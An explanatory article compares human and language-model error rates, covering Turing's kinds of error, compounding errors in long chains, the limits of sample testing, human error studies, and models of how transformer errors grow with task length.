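# Can machine reasoning be made free of error? Human and machine error rates compared

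## What counts as an error, and what zero would mean

People make mistakes when they add up figures, copy text, weigh evidence and draw conclusions. Computers have long had a reputation for avoiding them, because an ordinary program that adds two numbers gives the right sum every time. But language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, write text and work through problems using patterns from enormous amounts of human writing, and some of their fluent answers are false. Whether better training or more checking could bring their error rate (the share of answers or steps that are wrong) down to zero is hard to settle, partly because nobody can count errors before deciding what a right answer is.

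An error exists only relative to a standard, and standards can conflict. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a distinction from earlier work by Huang and colleagues. Factuality errors conflict with what people can verify about the world, and faithfulness errors conflict with the text or instructions that the user supplied. If a user asks a model to summarize a document that contains a wrong date, repeating the date would be a factuality error, but silently correcting it would be a faithfulness error.

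The answer key may also be wrong. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, compares language models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* puts the dataset's error rate at about 3%, with causes including ambiguous questions and websites that contradict one another. A model that knew every fact would lose marks on some of those questions, and could get a perfect score only by matching the key's mistakes.

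Theorists avoid the difficulty by stipulating what counts as an error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) divides all the plausible texts a model might produce into valid ones and errors, and defines the error rate as the probability that the model's output is an error. The definition is exact, but it leaves open who decides which texts are valid.

### Turing's two kinds of error

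A common objection to the idea of thinking machines was that machines, unlike people, cannot make mistakes. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied that this objection confused two kinds of mistake. An *error of functioning* happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how it was designed to. An *error of conclusion* happens when the machine works as designed but its output, read as a statement, is false.

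Errors of conclusion arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the output. Turing's crudest example was a machine that types "0 = 1" repeatedly although every part is working properly. His more serious example was a machine that draws general conclusions from the cases it has observed, a method that must sometimes lead to false results. English children reason this way, he wrote, when they decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. Turing added that philosophers like to discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions. These machines by definition never break down, so they make no errors of functioning, but their conclusions may still be false.

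Hardware faults are errors of functioning, and engineers can make them extremely rare. In *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing considered a memory that stores each binary digit as a charge of plus or minus 100 volts on a capacitor. Heat disturbs every reading slightly, so there is a minute chance of misreading a plus as a minus, and a job with enough steps would almost certainly give a wrong answer. But if each step takes at least as long as light needs to travel a centimetre, and the user will not wait more than 100 years, no job can run past about 10^20 steps, and this source of error is negligible even at that length.

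Most errors of language models are errors of conclusion, and the way developers build the models shows why. Developers first train a *base model* on a very large body of text. It learns how probable each next word (or fragment of a word) is, given the words before it, and uses those probabilities to produce text. In *post-training*, developers then reshape the model's answers by giving it worked examples, or by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic test, often to reduce false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, characterise next-word prediction as optimising plausibility, not correctness. A base model that produces a plausible falsehood has therefore done roughly what it was trained to do. When a model presents such a falsehood as fact, researchers call it a *hallucination*.

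A machine can give a wrong answer even when its hardware works correctly. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, which DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out its reasoning first, found by spelling the word letter by letter. New hardware cures a hardware fault, but DeepSeek-V3 would go on miscounting on flawless hardware. That difference matters even if one counts every false answer as a failure to function because the makers of an assistant intend its answers to be true.

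In his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* (1947), Turing told the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He was answering a specific argument. Logicians had proved that for certain logical systems no machine can sort every formula correctly into provable and unprovable. A machine that must never be wrong will therefore leave some formulas undecided, whereas a human mathematician, the argument ran, would look for new methods of proof and ought eventually to reach a decision on any of them. Turing replied that mathematicians also blunder while trying out new methods, that we overlook their blunders and give them another chance, and that fair play means treating the machine the same way. If it is allowed occasional wrong answers, it need not leave those formulas undecided. The theorems set no limit on the intelligence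 of a machine that is not expected to be infallible.

The remark is about a trade-off between staying silent and making errors. It doesn't set a minimum error rate for an intelligent machine or make mistakes a sign of intelligence. *Intelligent Machinery* does illustrate how mistakes and intelligence can occur together. As a schoolboy, the mathematician Gauss was supposedly asked to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54, and immediately wrote down 483, using a formula for the sum of evenly spaced numbers. A foolish teacher who wanted the numbers added one by one might call that a mistake. Turing then imagined a longer series that looks evenly spaced but contains 112 where the pattern requires 111. Gauss might apply his formula and get an answer that is off by one, while less intelligent pupils who added the numbers one by one would probably avoid that error.

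In 1950 Turing extended the point to machines that learn. He wrote that a learnt process does not give complete certainty of result, since otherwise nobody could unlearn it. This is a quick argument against a guarantee of correct results, and it does not show that every learnt process will in fact go wrong somewhere.

### Three meanings of zero

People who argue about whether machines could reach zero error often mean different things by "zero". The least demanding meaning is no errors on a finite set of problems, which is easy to achieve. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that consists of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It answers stored questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, works out well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". If the database is right, the program never outputs a false statement. They offer it as a counterexample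 to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, and it is a valid one, though the program would make a very poor assistant. An even simpler program, which always outputs "I don't know", makes no errors if that reply doesn't count as one.

"Zero" can also mean an error rate that one can make as small as one likes by using more resources. With Turing's capacitor, for example, a higher voltage makes misreadings rarer but never quite impossible. In the 1947 lecture he planned something similar for the ACE, the computer he was then designing. Programmers would have the machine frequently test identities that should hold if all was well, and stop with a signal when one failed. Each test takes machine time and catches some faults. In reasoning, the equivalent is to make repeated attempts and use checkers (people, programs or models that accept or reject a proposed answer). If some errors survive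 every repetition and every check, the method has an *error floor*, a level below which it cannot bring the rate, however many attempts and checks are added.

The strictest meaning of zero error is no error on any possible question, including questions nobody has thought of yet. The theorems behind Turing's remark rule this out for a machine that always answers, because on some classes of question such a machine must sometimes be wrong. A machine that may decline to answer can avoid those errors by leaving some questions unanswered. The theorems don't rule out a perfect score on an exam of a thousand questions, but that score would be little evidence of the machine's accuracy on all possible questions.

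### Long chains and clean samples

Much reasoning consists of many steps, and a small error rate per step can become a large one for the whole. Suppose that each of n steps goes wrong with probability e, that errors at different steps are independent, and that a single wrong step spoils the result. Then the chance that the whole chain is right is

success = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of e = 1% per step and n = 100 steps, the chance of getting every step right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The reasoner will therefore reach a wrong result in nearly two attempts out of three.

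| Per-step error rate | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% right | 37% right | almost never right |
| 0.1% | 99% right | 90% right | 37% right |
| 0.01% | 99.9% right | 99% right | 90% right |

Cutting the per-step error rate tenfold allows a chain about ten times as long at the same reliability. The formula applies to a clerk as much as to a program, though measured human rates vary with the task. Real reasoning departs from the formula's assumptions in both directions, since a reasoner may notice and correct an error, or one error may lead to another. Even when errors are not independent, the chance of at least one never exceeds n times e, so at 0.01% per step, a chain of 100 steps contains an error at most 1% of the time.

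The same formula explains why no test by sampling can establish an error rate of zero. Suppose a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions without a mistake. If its true error rate were 0.3%, it would still get all 1,000 right about one time in twenty, because 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, the tester can therefore rule out rates above roughly 0.3%, but not lower ones. The general limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a study has shown. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and warns against concluding from zero detected events that a treatment does not cause the suspected harm.

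A model that makes no errors in 1,000 single steps might still have a per-step error rate of 0.3%. At that rate, if errors at each step are independent, it would get about a quarter of 100-step chains wrong.

Even the 0.3% limit holds only if the test questions resemble the ones that come later and the grader notices the errors, which is doubtful when the answer key has faults. The limit is also higher for any part of the sample. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule applies to subgroups of patients, such as one age group. By the same arithmetic, if 50 of the 1,000 questions concern chemistry, the error rate in chemistry could still be as high as about 6% despite a perfect record.

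Only a proof or an exhaustive test of a finite set can establish that the error rate is zero. Turing took this view of numerical work in his 1947 lecture. He observed that a human calculator can use common sense to judge how accurate an answer is, but bounds on a computer's error must rest on proved inequalities. One could instead repeat the job several times with random variations in the rounding and see how far the answers spread. He thought such estimates wasted machine time and by their nature left "much in doubt", and that they could help the mathematician but not replace him.

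### Bias, noise, abstention and calibration

Two reasoners with the same error rate can err in different ways. *Bias* is error in the same direction each time, and *noise* is unwanted scatter between judgements of the same case. DeepSeek-V3's letter counts show both, since every answer was too high and the answers varied between 2 and 3. When Kalai and colleagues asked the same model for Adam Kalai's birthday, and requested an answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, which looks much more like noise. Averaging over many attempts reduces noise but not bias. Similarly, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that methods that flag unreliable answers by comparing several answers from one model can miss errors the model makes consistently.

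When a model can *abstain*, or decline to answer, its "error rate" can mean the share of all questions it gets wrong or the share of its answers that are wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article with the same title as the 2025 paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The newer model therefore made about a third as many errors across all questions, but roughly 54% of the answers it gave were wrong, against 76% for the older model. Most of the improvement came from abstaining more often, and the newer model answered slightly fewer questions correctly. Whether that is progress depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

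Sensible abstention requires a measure of confidence that tracks the truth. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. Kalai and colleagues use an example from the statistician Philip Dawid, in which a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it rains on about 70% of those days. Calibration is a weaker requirement than accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. A calibrated model will still be wrong on about one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Training can also make calibration worse. Charts that OpenAI published in 2023, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the base model of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after post-training.

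## How often people make errors, and how many they catch

People who write, calculate or program get a few actions in every hundred wrong, even when they are trying to be accurate. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), Raymond Panko, a business-school researcher at the University of Hawaii, puts the usual error rate for simple but nontrivial mental work at 1% to 5% of actions. Panko studies spreadsheets, but he regards them as one small case of a general pattern. In the 1980s, researchers studying human error in different fields found nearly the same error rates for tasks that were about equally demanding. The table gives the main figures Panko collected for lines of computer code and spreadsheet cells.

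| Source of the data | Error rate |
|---|---|
| More than 6,000 code inspections in industry | 1.9% of lines |
| National Software Quality Experiment | 2.0% of lines |
| 2,500 code inspections at Cisco Systems | 3.2% of lines |
| 2.5 million lines of code at AT&T | 3.7% of lines |
| 14 spreadsheet experiments with 967 people working alone | 3.9% of cells |

The rows are not strictly comparable. In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answer and can count every error, whereas code inspectors can count only the errors they notice, so the true rates for code are probably higher. Error rates also depend on the size of the "action". *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives rates of 0.2% to 0.5% for mechanical actions such as typing a word, and 2% to 5% for a whole sentence, line of code or formula. It puts people's accuracy on a whole document at 0%, because any document of reasonable length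 will contain a mistake.

Suppose that 3.9% of cells are wrong, that errors are independent, and that the final figure depends on 25 cells. By the formula for long chains of steps, the chance that at least one of those cells is wrong is 1 − 0.961^25, or about 63%. With 100 cells, it is about 98%.

Inspections of real spreadsheets fit this arithmetic. Panko combined several sets of inspections, most of them by commercial auditing firms. The inspectors typically spent days on each spreadsheet, and they found errors in 94% of the 85 they examined. Some of those errors may not have made the final figure badly wrong, and companies may have sent the auditors the spreadsheets that worried them most. In quicker inspections, which averaged just over three hours, Powell, Baker and Lawson found errors in 0.9% of cells, compared with 1.2% to 2.5% in inspections that took about a week. Researchers still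 use the range of 1% to 5% per cell, as in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026).

An average error rate of a few per cent can hide situations in which most people go wrong. *Kale* (2026) tested people on tasks that contained five suspected traps in ordinary spreadsheets. For four of the traps, between 30% and 83% of the people using a conventional program made the error, and nobody did for the fifth. When people used Kale, the paper's experimental spreadsheet system, those errors disappeared in four of the seven places where the traps occurred. These results suggest that the program's design also affects how often people make errors, although Panko maintains that people are error-prone and spreadsheet programs are not.

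Trained people who follow written procedures can make errors less than 1% of the time. Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024), in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examined records of licensed Korean nuclear plant operators handling simulated faults and emergencies. The operators made 189 errors in 31,962 opportunities, or about 0.6%. The rate varied widely with the task. They made one error in 6,930 comparisons of instrument readings, but 29 errors in 556 attempts (about 5%) at tasks such as cooling the reactor, where they had to keep adjusting the controls as the plant responded.

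### Why checking catches less than people expect

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. According to Panko's 2016 review, proofreaders catch 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones. One person inspecting computer code catches 20% to 40% of the errors in it, although his 2008 paper gave 40% to 60%, so the estimate is rough. In nine spreadsheet experiments with over 1,000 participants, people caught an average of 60% of the errors.

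Several inspectors together catch more errors than one, but fewer than they would if each missed errors independently of the others. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet containing eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals caught 63% of the errors, so three independent inspectors should have missed about 5% (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). The groups missed 17%. No group found an error in its meeting that all its members had missed alone, and one group left out an error that a member had found.

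One reason is that some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose each inspector catches 90% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones, and there are equally many of each. Each inspector still catches 60% on average, but three inspectors together will miss about 34% of the hard errors and almost none of the easy ones, or about 17% overall. Their mistakes are *correlated errors*, meaning they tend to fall on the same cases, even if the inspectors never speak to each other.

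How many errors people catch depends on the type of error. In a study by Anderson that Panko cites, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them found each of the three hardest errors, fewer than 60% found even the simplest, and nobody found all 14. In a 2008 paper, Panko roughly estimates that people catch 85% to 99% of slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% of wrong formulas, and almost none of the flaws in the design of the whole model, such as a missing cost. Adding inspectors does little to catch errors that none of them can recognise.

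Other misses are largely a matter of luck, and a second look helps with those. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people looked for a letter T among many Ls. Each display appeared twice, shuffled among the others. People missed 22% of the Ts that stood apart and 31% of those in a crowded cluster. Someone who misses 22% of Ts would miss the same one twice about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22) if misses were pure chance, and about 22% of the time if they depended only on the display. The results were much closer to chance. Wolfe and colleagues estimated that about 20% of the misses were tied to the display for isolated letters, and about 30% for crowded ones.

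They suggest that a second reader could reduce errors in other visual searches, such as cancer screening, if those misses are also mostly random. Misses may not always be random, however. In an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues that used a background resembling the texture of a breast X-ray, people were more likely to miss the faint targets both times.

How a second person takes part also matters. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, 59 highly experienced professionals looked for errors in one small program using seven methods. Judged on both errors found and cost, the most effective methods had two people test the program separately and then pool their findings.

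Crews that check their own and each other's work still leave many errors uncorrected. Park and colleagues report that nuclear operators in simulated digital control rooms corrected 65 of 251 errors (about 26%), either unprompted or after a colleague noticed the error. The operators were especially unlikely to correct errors in carrying out an action, fixing only 10 of 77.

People overestimate how well checking works because they remember the errors they fix and don't know about the ones they miss. In an experiment in Panko (2003), *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, business students built a small spreadsheet forecasting a company's income for two years, and then estimated the chance that they had made an error. The 35 who worked alone put the chance at 18% on average, but 86% of them had made one. When Panko showed one class these results and asked who thought they were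 among the few who had made no errors, well over half raised their hands.

In the same experiment, another 45 students built the spreadsheet in groups of three, each group sharing one computer. Only 27% of the groups made an error, compared with 86% of students working alone. The group figure is imprecise because there were only 15 groups, but the gap is large. The groups were still overconfident, putting their chance of an error at 13%.

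### What experience and care can do

Experience reduces errors at first and then stops helping much. Panko draws on a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttman, which estimates how much different working conditions multiply a person's normal error rate. The handbook counts people with more than six months' practice at a task as skilled, and its estimates for novices are never more than twice those for skilled workers. On step-by-step tasks, the two groups have the same error rate at the best level of stress, and both make twice as many errors as normal at very low stress, when people may stop paying attention.

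The nuclear data suggest a somewhat larger benefit from experience. Park and colleagues compared 36 licensed operators with 36 nuclear engineering students on two simplified simulators. On the simpler one, the students made errors at 0.94% of opportunities and the operators at 0.65%. On the more complex one, the students' rate was 0.95% and the operators' was 0.30% (28 errors in 9,360 opportunities), so the operators erred about a third as often. The students had taken relevant courses but had never run a plant, so the gap in experience was wider than that between new and veteran employees.

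Experienced people also make mistakes in complete pieces of work. Panko describes a 1987 study in which Brown and Gould asked nine highly experienced spreadsheet developers to build three spreadsheets each. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 63% contained errors, and every developer made at least one error. Experience may help even less with checking. Galletta and colleagues found that people with more spreadsheet experience inspected a spreadsheet faster but found no more of its errors.

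Limited attention restricts how much people can gain by taking more care. Code inspectors work in sessions of about an hour and read roughly 100 lines an hour, because their detection rate falls sharply if they go on for longer or read faster. Stopping to check does help. When Allwood watched students solve statistics problems, the students caught many errors through routine checks, even though they hadn't suspected anything was wrong. But many other errors aroused no suspicion, and the students never found them.

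These results support an error floor for one person working unaided, but the floor varies by task, since the same nuclear operators had very different error rates on different tasks. Other ways of organising the work can get below it. Software developers begin with roughly the same error rate as people who build spreadsheets, but according to Panko they remove about 90% of their errors before delivery, mainly by testing. Testing takes a large share of a project's resources, between 27% and 34% in one survey of 84 software projects, and all the teams in that survey said they had too little time for it.

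### Reasoning problems that most people fail

Many errors are mistakes in reasoning rather than slips of the finger or of attention. In one of Panko's spreadsheet experiments, 45% of the errors were in logic, such as using the wrong formula, and 23% were mechanical. Psychologists study faulty reasoning with short puzzles to which many people give the same wrong answer. These shared errors are a form of bias, so averaging more people's answers does not remove them.

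The psychologist Peter Wason devised the *selection task*, one of the best-known puzzles. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule?

The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Turning over the 4 is pointless because the rule doesn't say what must be behind an even number. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that in Wason's first results, only 5 of 128 students (4%) answered correctly, while 46% chose A and 4 and 33% chose only A. In later studies the success rate has stayed at about 10% or lower, according to *The Brain Structure and Intrinsic Characters of Falsification Thinking*. *Language models, like humans, show content effects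 on reasoning tasks* recounts that very few people gave a completely correct answer even after Wason explained, with examples, that they should not assume the rule also works in reverse.

People do much better when the rule concerns something familiar. In 1982 Griggs and Cox asked students to imagine they were police officers enforcing a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each card showed either a person's drink or a person's age. Nearly three-quarters of the students correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same as in Wason's version.

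Some psychologists deny that the usual answer to Wason's version is irrational. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, argued that people treat the cards as samples for learning about a general rule. Suppose you want to know whether a rare mushroom makes people ill. Asking a few ill people what they ate is sensible, but asking thousands of healthy people whether they ate the mushroom would mostly waste time. Choosing A and 4 follows the same strategy. This plausibly explains why people choose the 4, but Wason asked whether the rule held for the cards on the table, and for that question the strategy gives the wrong answer.

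The *bat-and-ball problem* needs only simple arithmetic. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is five cents. Many people immediately say ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Panko says that about half of people get it wrong. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that more than half of students at Harvard, MIT and Princeton gave the wrong answer, as did over 80% at some less selective universities.

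Kahneman's explanation is that people thinking quickly and intuitively replace the question with an easier one without noticing. They may read "a dollar more than the ball" as "a dollar". De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) tested whether people notice a difference between those two versions of the problem. People who answered ten cents were less confident on the real version than on the easier one, which suggests they had some sense that something was wrong.

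Misreading cannot explain all the errors. *The Formation and Revision of Intuitions* (Meyer and Frederick, 2023) reports 59 studies, mostly of the bat-and-ball problem, with more than 72,000 participants. Many people kept their first answer even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it.

In the *conjunction fallacy*, people judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who is outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They asked students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

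The dispute is over how people interpret the wording. They may take "bank teller" in the first option to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argued that many people understand "probable" in an everyday sense, such as plausible, and so are answering a different question. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments give each side some support. When they asked which statement people would rather bet on, which makes the meaning of "probable" less important, 56% still chose the second option. But in a similar problem about men who had had heart attacks, 65% made the error when asked for percentages, compared with 25% when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description.

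The wording therefore explains some of the failures on each puzzle but not all of them. A failure rate of 85% or 90% on one version of a puzzle is also poor evidence of how often people reason badly in daily life, because psychologists chose these puzzles for the mistakes they produce.

### Noise in professional judgement

For most professional judgements, such as a prison sentence or the premium for an unusual insurance policy, nobody can look up the right answer. Researchers can still detect errors by giving the same case to several people in the same role. If two of them give very different answers, at least one must be some way from the right one. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this a *noise audit*.

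In one audit, researchers asked underwriters at an insurance company, who set the price of policies, to price the same realistic cases. For pairs of underwriters, they divided the difference between the two prices by the average of the two. The company's executives expected a difference of about 10%. The median was 55%, which is the gap between premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 for the same customer. The company's claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, differed by 43%.

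The book also draws on a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.8 years on average. Some judges were harsher overall, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call *level noise*. Individual judges were also unusually harsh on some kinds of case and lenient on others, which the book calls *pattern noise*. Both had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 2.4 years. The judges worked from short written descriptions and saw no defendants, so the figures may not match those for real trials.

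The authors measure overall error by squaring each judgement's distance from the right answer and taking the average. The result has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. An audit measures only the noise. If all the judges' sentences were too long by an extra two years, they would still differ from one another by the same amount. The total error is therefore at least as large as the noise, but the audit doesn't measure how much bias adds to it.

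### One fatal error in ten billion decisions

People cause disasters far less often than these error rates seem to imply. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, notes that the United States has about one road death for every 100 million miles driven. Assuming a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, it estimates one fatal error in ten billion decisions. A similar estimate for airline pilots, assuming 100 chances to crash on each flight, gives about one in a billion. The post stresses that these numbers are rough, but argues that any reasonable version of them would make people look far more reliable than machine-learning systems.

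The estimate uses counted road deaths, but it also depends heavily on a guess that drivers make 100 decisions per mile. One reader replied that drivers make many decisions, but not 100 life-or-death ones per mile, because they can correct most wrong decisions with another. If a life-or-death decision came up only once in 1,000 miles, drivers would get about one in 100,000 of them fatally wrong. That is still an impressive record, but the error rate is 100,000 times higher than in the original estimate.

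Drivers also make many errors that kill nobody. Panko mentions a study in which drivers hit the wrong pedal about once an hour, which astonished the researchers, who had feared it would happen too rarely to measure. At an average of 40 miles an hour, that would be about 2.5 million pedal errors for every road death. Drivers usually have time to notice and brake, and other drivers can get out of the way.

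Engineers deserve some of the credit. Readers of the post pointed out that road and car designers have spent a century making crashes rarer and less deadly, and that surgery was much more dangerous before surgeons had modern tools and procedures. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a review of the workplace safety field, similarly recommends studying failures of whole systems as well as individual errors.

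One commenter answered that it may not matter whether people are reliable by nature. If they are reliable only with training and established methods that a machine cannot use, they are still the more reliable choice for the job. That is a fair way to compare a driver with a machine that might replace one, but it does not show that drivers rarely make mistakes. The same driver might still get one spreadsheet formula in 25 wrong when working at a desk.

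## How errors arise and add up inside language models

Language models are *autoregressive*, which means that each *token* (a word or fragment of a word) they produce depends on the ones before it. In a well-known argument from 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, claimed that long answers produced in this way are almost bound to go wrong. His argument assumes that the models cannot recover from mistakes as drivers do. Drivers make many mistakes but seldom crash, because they usually have time to correct them.

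### The argument from exponential drift

LeCun presented the argument in slides for a New York University debate and in a social media thread, which the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. He pictured all the correct answers to a question as a tree, in which each branch is an acceptable way to continue. If each token has probability e of leaving the tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, the same formula as for independent steps. LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem, and that a solution would need models that are fluent without being autoregressive. He still held this view in September 2025, when he told another audience that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

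The chance of a correct answer falls quickly even at low error rates. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that it drops to one half after about 70 tokens if e is 1%, and after about 700 tokens if e is 0.1%.

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is over its assumptions. Miranda lists three: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent of one another, and a model that has gone wrong never recovers. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model's training data might pull it back towards the truth.

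Even a modest chance of recovering from errors can keep a model on track for most of a long answer. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step while it is on track, and a 10% chance of getting back on track at each step after it has gone wrong. Its chance of being on track levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the answer is. Without recovery, it would still be on track after 1,000 steps in only about one in 23,000 attempts. Miranda proposes testing which of these two patterns fits real models better, especially when a program checks each step and the model can try again.

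A model that writes a wrong intermediate sum can still give the right final answer if it notices the error and corrects it. But if every token has to be right, as when a model copies out a long list, correcting an error later doesn't help. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant makes the related argument that a long output only has to make sense, not match a particular sequence. LeCun's tree already allows for many correct answers, so this argument is mainly a reason to think that e is small.

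### How small inaccuracies become wrong answers

In his argument, LeCun takes the error rate as given and does not explain where the errors come from. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offer an explanation for errors in mechanical tasks such as adding two long numbers. They focus on *attention*, the calculation that gives each earlier token a weight when the model computes the next one. To work out one digit of a sum, a model needs only one digit from each number and a carry. But they suggest that the model also gives irrelevant digits a little weight, and a longer text contains more of these digits.

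They imagine an ideal model that does the task perfectly, and assume that the real model behaves like a copy of it with slightly wrong settings. Just before producing a token, each model computes a list of numbers, and the error is the difference between the two lists. The model then outputs the token that best matches its list. A small error doesn't change the output, because the right token is still the best match. The output is wrong only when the size of the error passes a threshold, τ. Choosing the best match is a kind of rounding that removes small errors at every token, much as Turing's memory would ignore small changes in voltage.

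One wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, so accuracy depends on the largest error the model makes while producing it. Raju and Netrapalli assume that this error can point in q directions, which correspond roughly to the plausible wrong tokens. In each direction, its size follows a bell curve centred on zero with variance σ²c², where c is the length of the task and σ is a constant. The typical error therefore grows in proportion to the length. They expect this because the model uses the same slightly wrong settings on every token, so the inaccuracies tend to be in the same direction. If the inaccuracies were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the error would grow only with the square root of the length.

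They then define a noise rate, r = qσ²/τ², which compares the spread of the errors with the threshold. The chance that the largest error stays below the threshold is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function, a standard function in probability theory, and γ is its "incomplete" version. The same quantity has a simpler description. Draw q numbers from a standard bell curve, square them and add them up. The accuracy is the probability that the total is less than q/(rc²). When q = 2, the formula reduces to

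accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The table gives the results for r = 0.0001. For comparison, the last column uses LeCun's formula with a constant error rate of 0.46% per step, chosen so that the two results agree at length 100.

| Length of task | Raju and Netrapalli, q = 2 | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | almost 100% | 87% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 300 | 11% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

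A model that follows the middle column is almost perfect on short tasks and then deteriorates quickly, so good results on short tasks can give little warning of failure on longer ones. On very long tasks, its accuracy falls more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts, roughly in proportion to 1/c^q. Accuracy still approaches zero, so this account doesn't support the idea that a model could work indefinitely without error.

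Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on three *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and DeepSeek-R1. (Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.) They gave the models eight tasks, including reversing a list, adding, multiplying, and listing moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving disks between towers without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They used about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each model at each length.

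The formula matched the results well in almost every case. Raju and Netrapalli report that the simpler formula, (1 − r)^length, did not, although a formula with two adjustable numbers is expected to fit better than a formula with one. Their fitted noise rates also show how much the tasks differ. Accuracy falls to roughly 60% when the length reaches 1/√r, which gives the following lengths.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
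|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list (items) | 61 | 66 | 141 |
| Tower of Hanoi (moves) | 62 | 34 | 115 |
| Adding two binary numbers (digits in each) | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| Multiplying a number by 7,869 (digits) | 7 | 8 | 11 |

Ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. The model's accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers, and the formula did not fit its results at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths, which would break their assumption of one model with fixed, slightly wrong settings. So they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and made the model split the numbers into digits, pair the digits and carry step by step. With that prompt, the results followed the formula's curve.

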